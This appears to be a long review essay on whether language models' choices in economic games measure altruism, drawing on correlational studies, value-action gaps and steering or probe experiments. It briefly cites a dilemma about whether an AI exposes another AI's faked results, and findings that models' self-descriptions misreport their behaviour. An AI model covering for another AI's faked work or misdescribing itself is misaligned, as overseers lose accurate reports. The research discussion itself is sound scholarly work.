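A search of the preprint server arXiv for studies comparing economic games with agentic tasks or safety benchmarks found only one direct test. The search did not separately cover studies of negotiation or resource management, so others may exist. Research on economic games and research on these other tasks seem to have developed separately. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) treats economic games as a separate line of work from open-ended negotiation, and raises the question of what a model's behaviour in such a game is evidence of.

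Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested this directly in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They had 41 open models play six cooperation games. They then had teams of agents, with every agent in a team running on the same model, analyse data and write a scientific report using a shared budget. Another language model graded each report for accuracy, quality and completeness.

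They predicted the grades from the six game scores, three benchmark scores, the model's size and whether it reasons before answering. The table gives the change in each grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, associated with an increase of one standard deviation in each behaviour.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
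| Larger contributions to avert a shared loss | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Larger withdrawals for team production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Taking more from a common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Taking more when players can punish each other | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Larger contributions to the group in a public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that a model's disposition to cooperate can be measured and is distinct from its general ability. But models that contributed more in the public goods game, the most familiar of the six, wrote less accurate and much less complete reports.

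The two common-pool games differ only in whether players can pay to punish each other, yet their effects on quality are large and opposite. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the models' sensitivity to punishment. It could also be a statistical artefact, because a formula can give large opposite weights to two scores that rise and fall together. If a model took one standard deviation more in both games, its predicted quality would be only 0.131 higher.

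Withdrawals for team production are the only behaviour related in the same direction to all three grades, but they are hard to interpret. In this game, ten workers take units from a shared pool to do their part of a job. If they all take the same whole number of units, the project succeeds only when each takes at least six, so taking ten is wasteful and taking two is shirking. Kumar and colleagues read small withdrawals as saving resources for others, but the model could instead be leaving the work to its teammates.

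The estimates are also less precise than they look, because the formula has no term for other differences between models and so treats results from the same model as independent. The analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, but each model has only one score per game, so the estimates for six game scores and five controls are effectively based on 41 models.

The games might still be useful for choosing a model for this kind of teamwork, since a full set takes about 1.5 minutes and a single run of the project takes about 10. But the agents in a team share one goal, and none of them has to give anything up for someone else. So even if the games predict how good a team's report will be, a good report is not evidence of altruism.

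### Preferences predict advice better than effort

Researchers have tested more thoroughly whether other kinds of choice predict behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models which they preferred in every pairing of 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models which of the two a user should donate to. For each model, the rankings from the two questions correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

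These correlations are much higher than any in the human research on games, but the two questions are also much more alike than a dictator game and everyday life. The correlations also compare recipients within one model, so they cannot show that models that are more generous in a test are more generous elsewhere.

The same preferences barely affected how well the models performed on tasks. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the strongest correlation between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. Preferences made no detectable difference on harder tasks that required tools, but that comparison used only ten recipients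 and could have missed a small effect.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested effort more directly. They had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and estimated how much each model valued each outcome. The estimates correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. Entries written for outcomes the model valued highly won only 51.2% of comparisons with entries written for outcomes it valued little, which is indistinguishable from chance.

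The models could have done better. When Zhou and Ackerman added an instruction to try hard, the new entries won 76.8% of comparisons. The models also responded to consequences, since entries that would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no sponsor. But many of the ordinary outcomes involved saving somebody's life, and a writer could have good reason to try equally hard for any of them.

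Effort may also show up in a model's persistence rather than the quality of its work. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money.

Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences when a user needs something done. If so, how much a model gives in a dictator game might predict how it would advise someone to divide an inheritance, but not how hard it would work for a person it had no reason to favour.

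### Questionnaires and behaviour

The largest body of indirect evidence concerns what models report about themselves. Contreras found that models' self-ratings on reliable scales disagreed with the same models' answers to scenarios, and also compared the self-ratings with open-ended behaviour. Twenty-five models answered 20 everyday prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies for tendencies such as caution and wordiness. Across models, the correlation between the self-ratings and people's ratings averaged only 0.09.

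Models' self-descriptions and people's ratings agreed best on wordiness, but the correlation was only 0.40, which is not clearly different from zero with 25 models. People's ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them does not explain the weak agreement. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

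Contreras also found that models' self-ratings of a broad tendency to engage with users and adapt to them correlated at 0.53 with grades given by other language models, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. A study that tests games against behaviour graded by a model could find similarly misleading agreement. Kumar and colleagues relied on such grades, although they compared 50 of them with human experts' grades.

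Scores on different questionnaires can also correlate without predicting behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality. Models with higher sexism scores also had higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47, as psychologists would expect from research on people. The models also wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advised people facing moral dilemmas. The test scores were at best weakly related to this behaviour, and for sexism and racism the relation was negative. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but its letters for women emphasised their warmth, a stereotype that can hurt a candidate's chances.

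Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. They could compare only 16 models on these tasks, so a correlation had to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, and they used just one task for each attribute. The negative correlations may therefore be due to chance, but the study does not support the idea that a low score means fair treatment.

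*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) seems to support the same conclusion, but its evidence is weaker. It compared 12 models' answers to personality questionnaires with their risk-taking, social bias, honesty and readiness to give in to a user's opinion. About 24% of the links between answers and behavior were statistically significant, and only 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, when chance alone would give 50%. However, the study looked for these links within each model, across runs that differed only in system prompt, temperature and random seed, so there may have been little real variation to predict.

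The persona experiment is more informative. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on how often they gave in to users. Qwen3 235B was an exception to the general pattern, with 82% of the links between its self-reports and its behavior running in the same direction as in humans. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but neither was clearly better than chance. Self-reports may become more informative in larger models, but one clear case out of twelve is weak evidence for this.

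### Stated values and choices

A model's stated values can also differ from the values its choices imply. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose between pairs drawn from 16 values, such as privacy and care. They then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas, such as whether to expose another AI's faked results when this would halt promising medical trials. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in their choices. The two rankings correlated at −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. With only 16 values, neither correlation is reliably different from zero, so the stated rankings were uninformative about the models' choices rather than the reverse of them.

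Other studies also find gaps between the values models state and what they do. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports that these gaps vary with the value, the culture and the topic in six models. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) finds a gap between models' answers to a standard values questionnaire and their choices in realistic scenarios. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared stated values with the dialogue that models wrote for 4,941 scenarios, and found that explicit reasoning did not close the gap. Part of the gap may come from how it is measured. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) show in *Mind the Gap* that its size depends on how researchers ask, and warn in particular about forcing a choice between two options.

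Chiu and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that choices in short scenarios can predict differences between models. Across 28 models, they compared the values implied by each model's choices in the dilemmas with its score on HarmBench, which tests whether models resist requests for harmful help. Models that put more weight on privacy, truthfulness or respect tended to be safer, with correlations of 0.51, 0.43 and 0.40 respectively.

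But models that put more weight on care were less safe (−0.48). Someone going by the value's name would probably have predicted the opposite. Developers who train their models to protect privacy may also train them harder to refuse dangerous requests, so the developer's name might predict HarmBench scores just as well.

### Would games do better than questionnaires?

Games may predict a model's behavior elsewhere better than self-reports do. A model gives up nothing by agreeing that sharing is good, but one that shares in a dictator game keeps less money, at least on paper. Choices may also be more consistent than self-descriptions. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices in Chiu and colleagues' dilemmas scored 0.762 for consistency across different contexts, compared with 0.550 for its stated values across different wordings. GPT-4o's figures were closer,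 at 0.692 and 0.629. A request to divide $100 is also less likely to trigger a trained refusal than a statement about women is.

A gift in a dictator game is a short answer to a recognisable test, and the model loses nothing real by giving. An agent at work has a user, instructions and a job to finish, any of which may affect its behaviour more than its attitude to an anonymous partner does. Abels and colleagues estimated values from simple choices, and those values mispredicted the last round of a game with similar payoffs. Handling a customer's complaint differs much more from those simple choices than that game did. If models are like people in this respect, games that closely resemble the job will predict behaviour in it best.

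### A study that could settle the question

The number of models needed depends on how strong a correlation the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, they need about

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r)]² + 3

Detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires 85 models. Detecting one of 0.14, the average correlation between people's choices in laboratory games and their behaviour in the field, requires about 400. There are not that many independent models to test, and Kumar and colleagues' 41 models came from only 12 families.

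Researchers could instead take, for example, three open models from different developers and train 90 variants of each on different mixtures of text. Some mixtures would contain many examples of people making sacrifices to help others, and some would contain many examples of hard bargaining, but none would contain economic games. Variants of the same model would share a developer and have similar capabilities, so comparing them would remove much of the influence of both.

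Each variant would first play several games under several wordings. It would then work as an agent that needs all its database searches for its own job, while another user's agent asks for some of them. The researchers would use the logs to calculate the average share of searches it gave away over many such jobs, so no language model would have to grade anything. They would also record each variant's benchmark scores, its answers to an altruism questionnaire and how much of $100 it would leave in a savings account.

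The test is whether gifts in the games still predict sharing at work after the researchers account for the original model, the benchmark scores and the other answers. If the remaining correlation were zero across all 270 variants, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.12 to 0.12. That would rule out even the weak relationship found in people and count heavily against using the games to measure altruism in models like these. If the savings question predicted sharing as well as the gifts did, that would also count against the games, because the gifts might then reflect only a habit of naming large or small numbers.

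## What do steering experiments show about altruism inside a model?

Researchers who can download a model can change its activations while it plays a game and see whether its choices change. Borsboom and colleagues' account of validity makes this kind of evidence relevant, because under it differences in altruism must cause differences in gifts. Several groups have found directions in models' activations that make the models give more, and some of these directions also change how the models play other games. It is much less clear that the directions represent concern for the other player. Most of the results could also come from a word in the prompt, a preference for certain numbers or a role the prompt assigns.

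### How steering works

At each layer, Llama 3.1-8B represents each token as an activation of 4,096 numbers. To make a steering vector, researchers run a model on generous text and on selfish text, average the activations for each, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean activation for generous text − mean activation for selfish text

They then add a multiple of this vector to the activation h while the model works on a new prompt:

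h′ = h + βv

A positive coefficient β pushes the model towards the generous text and a negative one towards the selfish text. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 3) for generous text and (1, 4) for selfish text. The steering vector would be (2, −1). If a neutral prompt produced the activation (2, 5), steering with β = 1 would change it to (4, 4), and β = −1 would change it to (0, 6).

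The subtraction removes what the two sets of text have in common, such as the rules of the game, and keeps all their differences. If the generous texts are also more polite, or if larger numbers follow them, the vector will contain those differences too.

A sparse autoencoder helps researchers see what such a vector contains. It is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

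h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is that feature's strength in the current text. Nearly all the strengths are zero in any one text. People can often guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it or the words it makes more likely. Researchers can then steer with selected features instead of the whole difference between two sets of text.

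In *activation patching*, researchers run a model on two prompts and copy part of the activations from one run into the other. If the answer changes, the copied part affects the answer.

### Features that change giving

Zhang and colleagues used all three methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model gave 46.4% under a neutral prompt, 49.1% as a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% as a "selfish" one. They looked for features that differed between the generous and selfish prompts, and kept only those that differed in the same direction across nine pairs of prompts, to avoid features tied to one wording. Some pairs used other sums of money or words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They selected 2,048 features, about 0.024% of the total, mostly in the middle layers.

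The researchers then sorted the features by the kind of task that activated them. A group of 328 features was relatively more active on arithmetic, logic and other reasoning problems than on tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive. When they copied this group's values from the selfish run into the generous run, the average gift fell by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two personas. Copying the values of 328 features chosen at random from those left unsorted lowered it by 0.6 points.

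Patching needs a second run to copy from, so Zhang and colleagues also built a steering vector from 655 of the features, weighting each by how much its strength differed between the two prompts. When they added this vector under the neutral prompt, positive steering moved gifts towards an equal split, and negative steering moved them towards zero.

The same vector also changed behavior in games not used to build it. In the trust game, the average investment rose from 16.4% of the money to 43.2% with positive steering and fell to 2.8% with negative steering. Positive steering also raised ultimatum offers, contributions to a public good, and gifts in dictator games where the recipient received four times or a quarter of the amount given.

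This is better evidence of a shared cause than a correlation between games, because the researchers changed one thing inside one model and several choices shifted together. But the vector mostly captures the effect of the word "selfish", which lowered the gift by 24.3 points from the neutral prompt, while "generous" raised it by only 2.7.

### Generosity or the number 50?

Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gave its answer. The generous run was then about to produce a number near 50, and the selfish run was usually about to produce a lower one. The difference between the two runs' activations could therefore reflect the upcoming number as well as any attitude behind it.

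The words associated with the influential features don't show whether those features represent fairness or a preference for middling numbers. One type makes the model more likely to print "split" and "50", and another promotes "middle" and "intermediate". Zhang and colleagues classed both as fairness features because their list of fairness words includes "50", "40", "60" and "middle", while their list for self-interest includes "0" and "small". A feature that only favoured middling numbers would therefore count as a fairness feature. Features linked to emotional words such as "hate" and "fun" had little effect on gifts.

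To check that steering didn't just change numbers in general, the researchers tried the vector on three puzzles. In one, a patch of lily pads doubles every day and covers a lake in eight days, and the model has to say when it covered half the lake. Steering barely changed the answers to any of the puzzles. The vector therefore doesn't disrupt every numerical answer, but it could still favour 50 when the model has no strong reason to give another number.

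For example, suppose steering adds 3 to the score of "50" relative to every other answer. If "7" leads "50" by 10 in the lily pad puzzle, the model will still be about 1,100 times as likely to print "7" as "50" after steering. If "0" leads "50" by only 1 in a dictator game, the same steering reverses their order and makes "50" about seven times as likely as "0".

A stricter placebo would ask for an amount of money when no amount is correct and nobody else is affected. Zhang and colleagues steered the model in two tasks of this kind, in which it invested part of $100 in a risky asset or saved it for a year. They included these tasks because people's attitudes to risk and time may be related to their social preferences. A shift in the model's answers could therefore come from related preferences or from a tendency to name certain numbers.

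A clearer hint comes from the ultimatum game, where positive steering raised the lowest offer that the model would accept as responder. Greater concern for the proposer should lower that minimum, because rejecting an offer leaves the proposer with nothing. A stronger dislike of unequal treatment would raise it, and so would a bias towards the number 50.

### When accepting an offer counts as altruism

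Another study labelled the responder's choices the other way round. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, offered Llama-3.3-70B between 10 and 100 tokens out of 100 that a proposer had to divide. They labelled each accepted offer "high altruism" and each rejected offer "low altruism". They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the model's activations:

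score = w · h + b

The vector w points in the direction that best separates the two labels, so researchers can also use it for steering. Adding it to the activations shifted the lowest offer the model would accept, and researchers could target thresholds from 30 to 60 tokens. The method controls acceptance fairly well, but acceptance is a poor measure of altruism.

Suppose a responder values its own money fully and the proposer's money at a fraction a. Accepting an offer of s tokens out of 100 is worth

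U = s + a(100 − s)

and rejecting it is worth nothing. For any positive offer, U is positive whether a is 0, 0.5 or 1. A completely selfish responder and a completely altruistic one both accept everything, so acceptance says nothing about a. A rejection suggests something else, such as a dislike of inequality or a wish to punish the proposer.

Without a persona, the model began accepting offers at about 30 tokens, but when Fan and colleagues told it to be altruistic, it began at 10. An altruist would accept lower offers, but this change also brings the model closer to the self-interested strategy of accepting any positive amount.

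The probe may detect the size of the offer rather than a motive. The model usually accepted large offers and rejected small ones, so offer size alone would have predicted most of the labels correctly. A better design would hold the offer fixed and change what rejection does to the proposer. If the proposer keeps the money after a rejection, avoiding harm to the proposer is no longer a reason to accept.

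The two studies' labels also conflict. Zhang and colleagues' "generous" vector raises the lowest offer the responder will accept, which leads to more rejections. The responder would therefore count as less altruistic under Fan and colleagues' labels.

### A vector from moral dilemmas

*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) avoided some of these problems by building its vector from text that was not about economic games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charity, volunteering and helping colleagues. The researchers collected answers to each dilemma under five altruistic and five non-altruistic instructions. GPT-4.1 mini rated the answers for altruism from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. They then averaged the activations of Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, over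 each whole answer, which makes the vector less likely to encode a single number that the model is about to print.

The researchers added the vector at layer 20 of 28. With β = 3, the average gift in the dictator game rose from $15 to $55. A pull towards an equal split can't fully explain this rise, because it could not raise the average above $50. Positive steering also made the model cooperate more often in the prisoner's dilemma, where it answers with a word rather than an amount, so a preference for particular numbers can't explain all of the vector's effects.

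A pull towards large numbers might still explain some of the steering effect. Sun and Zhang report amounts for three games in which being kinder always means naming a larger number: the dictator game, the ultimatum game and an "apology" game, where the model can compensate a player it caused to lose $100. They also ran a game in which two players take fish from a shared lake, where being considerate means naming a smaller number. A fall in the catch would have been strong evidence against a pull towards large numbers, but their main results for this game are GPT-4.1 mini's ratings of altruism, not the number of fish taken.

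Negative steering made the model slightly more self-interested as β fell to −2, but stronger steering in that direction raised its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games. With selfish instructions, the model's activations lay at much the same point along the vector as with no instruction. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction inside the model.

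Part of the asymmetry may come from how much each model gave before steering. Qwen gave only $15, so it had little room to give less, whereas Llama started near an equal split and had little room to become fairer. These starting points cannot explain why strong negative steering raised offers. The steering may have disrupted the model's general ability to respond, since extreme steering in either direction also made the answers less coherent, and the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

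### Sounding forgiving and acting forgiving

Steering changed Qwen's explanations as well as its choices. In the dictator game, the word "kind" appeared 1.1 times per answer at β = 3 and almost never without steering. The word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at β = −3 and 0.2 times without steering. But explanations and choices did not always change by the same amount. In the apology game, GPT-4.1 mini's ratings of altruism tripled between β = 0 and β = 5, while the compensation rose by only half.

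The gap between ratings and choices was wider for forgiveness. Sun and Zhang built a second vector in the same way, from answers that gave people a second chance and answers that did not. Positive steering raised the ratings of forgiveness in every game, but the model's choices became less forgiving in a trust game with a partner who had betrayed it, a costly punishment game and a partner choice game. In the trust game, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and then cautiously sent about $30. Without steering, its responses tended to express sympathy for the partner's difficulties and focus on the possible gains from investing.

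An experimenter who measured only the language would have concluded that the vector made the model more forgiving. GPT-4.1 mini selected the examples for the vector and scored the results, so the vector may have captured language that GPT-4.1 mini rates as forgiving. Economic games are useful here because researchers can compare the model's choice with its explanation.

Sun and Zhang also made vectors for the model's predictions about other players. Steering with these vectors changed its predictions of other players' generosity more than the original altruism vector did. The model therefore seems to represent its own generosity and other people's at least partly separately. In the ultimatum game, a researcher could steer the model's generosity and its predictions separately to see which changes the offer.

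### A direction that depends on the word "Cooperate"

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) studied the prisoner's dilemma over 50 rounds. When asked to answer without reasoning, three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round against copies of themselves, while Llama-3-8B almost always defected.

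They extracted a direction from Llama-3-8B by subtracting its average activations on contrasting prompts, and added it back at three layers. Without steering, the model gave cooperation a probability of 0.393 on their test prompts. A coefficient of −5 lowered this probability to 0.005, while a coefficient of 10 raised it to 0.821 and one of 15 to 0.974. The model's writing was already visibly worse at 10.

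In the stag hunt, each player chooses Stag or Hare. Both do best if both choose Stag, but Hare is safer for a player who doubts the other. The more strongly the researchers steered the model in the "cooperative" direction, the less likely it became to choose Stag (rank correlation −0.82). If the direction represented a general willingness to cooperate, steering should have made the model more likely to choose Stag.

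Lekeas and Stamatopoulos point out that the direction can't simply encode the word "Defect", because it also affects a game that uses different words. That is a fair inference, but a disposition to act for mutual benefit is also hard to reconcile with the results, because the direction gave no steady control over two other games. In one, the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. In the other, one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ.

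They also tested what made the larger models cooperate. These models still cooperated at least 89% of the time on average when the researchers removed the game's name and rescaled its payoffs. When they changed only the labels, from "Cooperate" and "Defect" to "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%.

The activations also depended on the words used as labels. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used a *logit lens*, which applies the model's final step to activations from earlier layers to see which answer is more probable at each layer. With the original labels, Defect was more probable through most of Llama-3-8B's layers. The probability of Cooperate then rose to 0.952 near the end, before falling to 0.393 at the last layer. This late rise did not occur with the shapes as labels, or in six other games with neutral labels.

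The researchers conclude that the words trigger the tendency to cooperate. They base this on the model's choices and the lens, not on steering the version with shapes. Still, their finding raises the serious possibility that altruism vectors also capture a word association, especially vectors built by changing "selfish" to "generous". A researcher could test such a vector in a game that avoids words such as "give" and "share" and describes the options only by what each player would receive.

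### Does the model use the direction?

A vector can change a model's choices even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to make them. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found an example when they repeated their extraction on three new sets of prompts. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The three new vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with similarities of at least 0.978, but they were nearly at right angles to the original, with similarities between -0.016 and 0.016.

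Both the new and original vectors changed the model's choices when the researchers added enough of them, while three random vectors had only erratic effects. The researchers then used a stricter test called *clamping*, which replaces the part of the activation along a vector with a fixed value and leaves the rest alone. Clamping the original vector moved the probability of cooperation from 0 to 0.925, but clamping the new ones at the strongest positive setting raised it to no more than 0.51. The same procedure had therefore produced two unrelated vectors that could steer the model, but only one seemed to carry much of the information behind its choice. The altruism vectors would be more convincing if they passed the clamping test.

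Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, tried to steer the effect of a persona's gender on how much Llama 3.1-8B gave in a dictator game. Ma varied the persona's age and gender, whether the instructions allowed taking as well as giving, and whether the players would meet afterwards. The gender vector was the average activation for female personas minus the average for male ones. Ma removed the parts that overlapped with the other variables, then kept only the part that lay along a "decision vector", the difference between activations when the model gave $10 and when it gave nothing.

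Ma tried 61 coefficients at each of 31 layers and ran 1,000 games with each of the 1,891 resulting versions. In 320 versions, female personas differed significantly from male ones in how often they gave anything. Female personas gave more often in 315 of these, including versions with a negative coefficient, which should have had the opposite effect. The size of the difference was almost unrelated to the coefficient, with a correlation below 0.05 in either direction.

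Steering may not have affected the gender difference. In the unsteered games, female personas were somewhat more likely to give, with an estimated coefficient of 0.211 and a standard error of about 0.19. If that estimate is right, repeating the unsteered experiment would produce a significant result in favour of female personas about 20% of the time and in favour of male personas about 0.1% of the time. The corresponding rates in Ma's steered games were 16.7% and 0.3%.

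The method gives a reason to expect this. Ma kept only the part along the decision vector, so gender affected the length and sign of the injected vector but not the line it lay on. Adding this vector pushes male and female personas alike towards giving or not giving, so it could change the average gift while leaving the difference between the personas about the same. Ma says the study concerns representations inside the model and does not establish that they match human behaviour.

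### What could explain the transfer between games?

Despite these problems, the successful transfers show that at least some models reuse something inside them when they play different games. Cook and colleagues provide further evidence with steering vectors, which they built by telling models to be either "rationally optimizing" or "fair and equitable" in a story about currency trading with the same structure as a dictator game. The vectors then shifted four models' offers in the ordinary dictator game, so whatever they changed was not specific to one description of the game. Even Gemma 3, which otherwise always offered nothing, moved towards an equal split at extreme settings.

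But the shared cause could be the role the model is playing. Zhang and colleagues, Sun and Zhang, and Cook and colleagues all built their vectors by contrasting instructions to behave well with instructions to behave selfishly. To follow such an instruction, a model has to keep track of the character it is supposed to play, and that information should affect its behavior in every game. Steering may therefore work like a persona prompt. If so, these experiments show how the model follows an instruction to be generous, but not why it gives without one.

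An emotional state could also be the shared cause. *MetaSteer* (2026) steers models towards anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness and compares the changes in giving, offers and acceptance with those found in people. If making a model sound happier also makes it give more, a larger gift alone does not show that a vector represents altruism. Zhang and colleagues' patching results count somewhat against an emotional explanation for Llama, because the features linked to emotional words had little effect.

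Researchers can distinguish between some explanations by choosing tasks where those explanations predict different changes. The table shows what each explanation predicts a "generous" vector will do when there is $100 to divide.

| What the model decides | Concern for the other player | Preference for equal payoffs | Pull towards 50 | Pull towards larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift, when the recipient gets four times the amount | Rises | Moves towards $20 | Moves towards $50 | Rises |
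| Gift, when the recipient gets a quarter of the amount | Rises | Moves towards $80 | Moves towards $50 | Rises |
| Amount to keep in an ordinary dictator game | Falls | Moves towards $50 | Moves towards $50 | Rises |
| Lowest acceptable ultimatum offer | Falls | Moves towards $50 | Moves towards $50 | Rises |

In the first row, a gift of $20 leaves both players with $80. In the second, a gift of $80 leaves both with $20. Zhang and colleagues found that positive steering raised gifts in both cases, but whether this favours equality depends on how large the gifts become. If they rise well above $20 in the first case, steering is creating inequality in the recipient's favour. The last row is the only one where the direction of change they report contradicts concern for the other player.

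The table doesn't show whether the model is generous or is playing a generous character, because both should lead to the same choices. To test this, researchers could remove the features, by setting each to its average strength on unrelated text, instead of pushing them towards their selfish values. They would first do this with a neutral prompt and see whether the gift falls from 46.4%. They would then repeat it while the model works as an agent that can share its database searches with another user's agent, with no instruction to be generous. If gifts and sharing both fell while the model did the rest of its job equally well, the features would be part of what makes it generous by default. If both stayed the same and only the persona prompts lost their effect, the features would mainly represent the instruction to play a character.

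## Why might a model's internal geometry differ from human constructs?

If researchers found features whose removal made a model less generous both in games and at work, they would have found part of what makes the model generous, but it might not be altruism as psychologists use the word. Psychologists mostly infer constructs from how people differ, so altruism is a scale on which some people score higher than others. But a direction in a model's activations belongs to a single system, and the angle between two directions describes how activations are arranged within that system. The two kinds of structure sometimes partly match, but they don't have to.

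### Differences between people and processes within a person

Skilled typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, so speed and accuracy are positively correlated across typists. But any one typist who speeds up makes more mistakes, so a researcher who knew only the correlation would wrongly advise a typist to type faster to improve accuracy.

In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell argue that this problem affects most psychological research. They rely on the ergodic theorems, mathematical results about when an average over many individuals equals an average over time for one of them. Analyses of differences between people apply to an individual only if everyone follows the same process and that process doesn't change over time, which is rarely true.

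*Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes a comparison by Fisher and colleagues using data from six samples. Across people, fear and avoidance always rose together. Within individuals, the relation varied much more, and a few people were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* reports a similar mismatch among people who did the same mental tasks for about half a year. It suggests that daily ups and downs reflect short-term processes, while differences between people result from a much longer history. Differences between language models likewise reflect how developers trained them, whereas a direction in a model's internal geometry describes how that one finished model works.

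In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom and colleagues show why ordinary test data cannot settle whether a statistical model that holds across people also holds within each person. Suppose 70% of people as intelligent as John answer a question correctly. Each of them might have a 70% chance of getting it right, or 70% might always get it right and the rest never. The assumption that the same model holds in both cases, across people and within each person, is called *local homogeneity*. It cannot be tested in people, because a researcher would have to ask John the same question many times and erase his memory after each answer.

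The philosopher Weinberger objected that an attribute can't be a cause unless it acts within individuals. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that this argument shows how strong the assumptions are behind models that treat attributes as causes. A good altruism questionnaire could therefore rank people correctly even if no single mechanism inside each person corresponded to the score.

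### Why angles and correlations can disagree

To measure how strongly an activation h points along a direction u, researchers multiply the corresponding numbers and add up the results. This gives a reading, written u · h. Over many texts, the readings along two directions u and v have the correlation

correlation = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Cosine similarity is the same formula without Σ:

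cosine = uᵀv / √(uᵀu × vᵀv)

The two are sure to agree only if all coordinates vary equally and independently. Otherwise they can differ completely, as two invented examples show. In both, an activation has only two numbers, each with a variance of 1. The direction for altruism is u = (1, 0), and the direction for trust is v.

| Trust direction v | Covariance of the two numbers | Cosine | Correlation of the readings | Change in the trust reading when a researcher adds u |
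|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | −0.75 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

In the first row, the directions are at right angles, yet texts with a high altruism reading usually have a high trust reading too. In the second, the directions are fairly close, but the readings are uncorrelated because the numerator of the correlation formula is 0.6 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0.

As the last column shows, the cosine between two directions predicts how steering along one changes the reading along the other at the same layer. Adding u to an activation changes the reading along v by u · v, which equals the cosine when both vectors have length 1. A correlation describes which readings occur together when nobody intervenes, and psychologists built their constructs from that kind of evidence. However, the correlation in the table compares texts within one model, whereas a psychologist would compare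 individuals.

Cosines also depend on the scale of the coordinates. If a researcher halves the second number in every activation and doubles the second number in every direction, the readings and correlations stay the same. But v changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 1.6), and its cosine with u falls from 0.6 to 0.35. Halving the second number in the directions and doubling it in the activations would instead raise the cosine to 0.83. A researcher could rescale a simple network's weights in the same way without changing its answers. The normalisation steps in real language models limit such rescaling, but the size of a cosine still depends partly on scales that have no psychological meaning.

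### How the method of extraction changes the angles

The angle between two concepts' directions in a model depends on what researchers contrast each concept with. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) showed this in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* by training probes on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, for six concepts unrelated to morality, such as tense and topic. The average cosine between the directions was 0.013 when each concept had its own matched set of neutral sentences, but 0.53 when all six shared one set.

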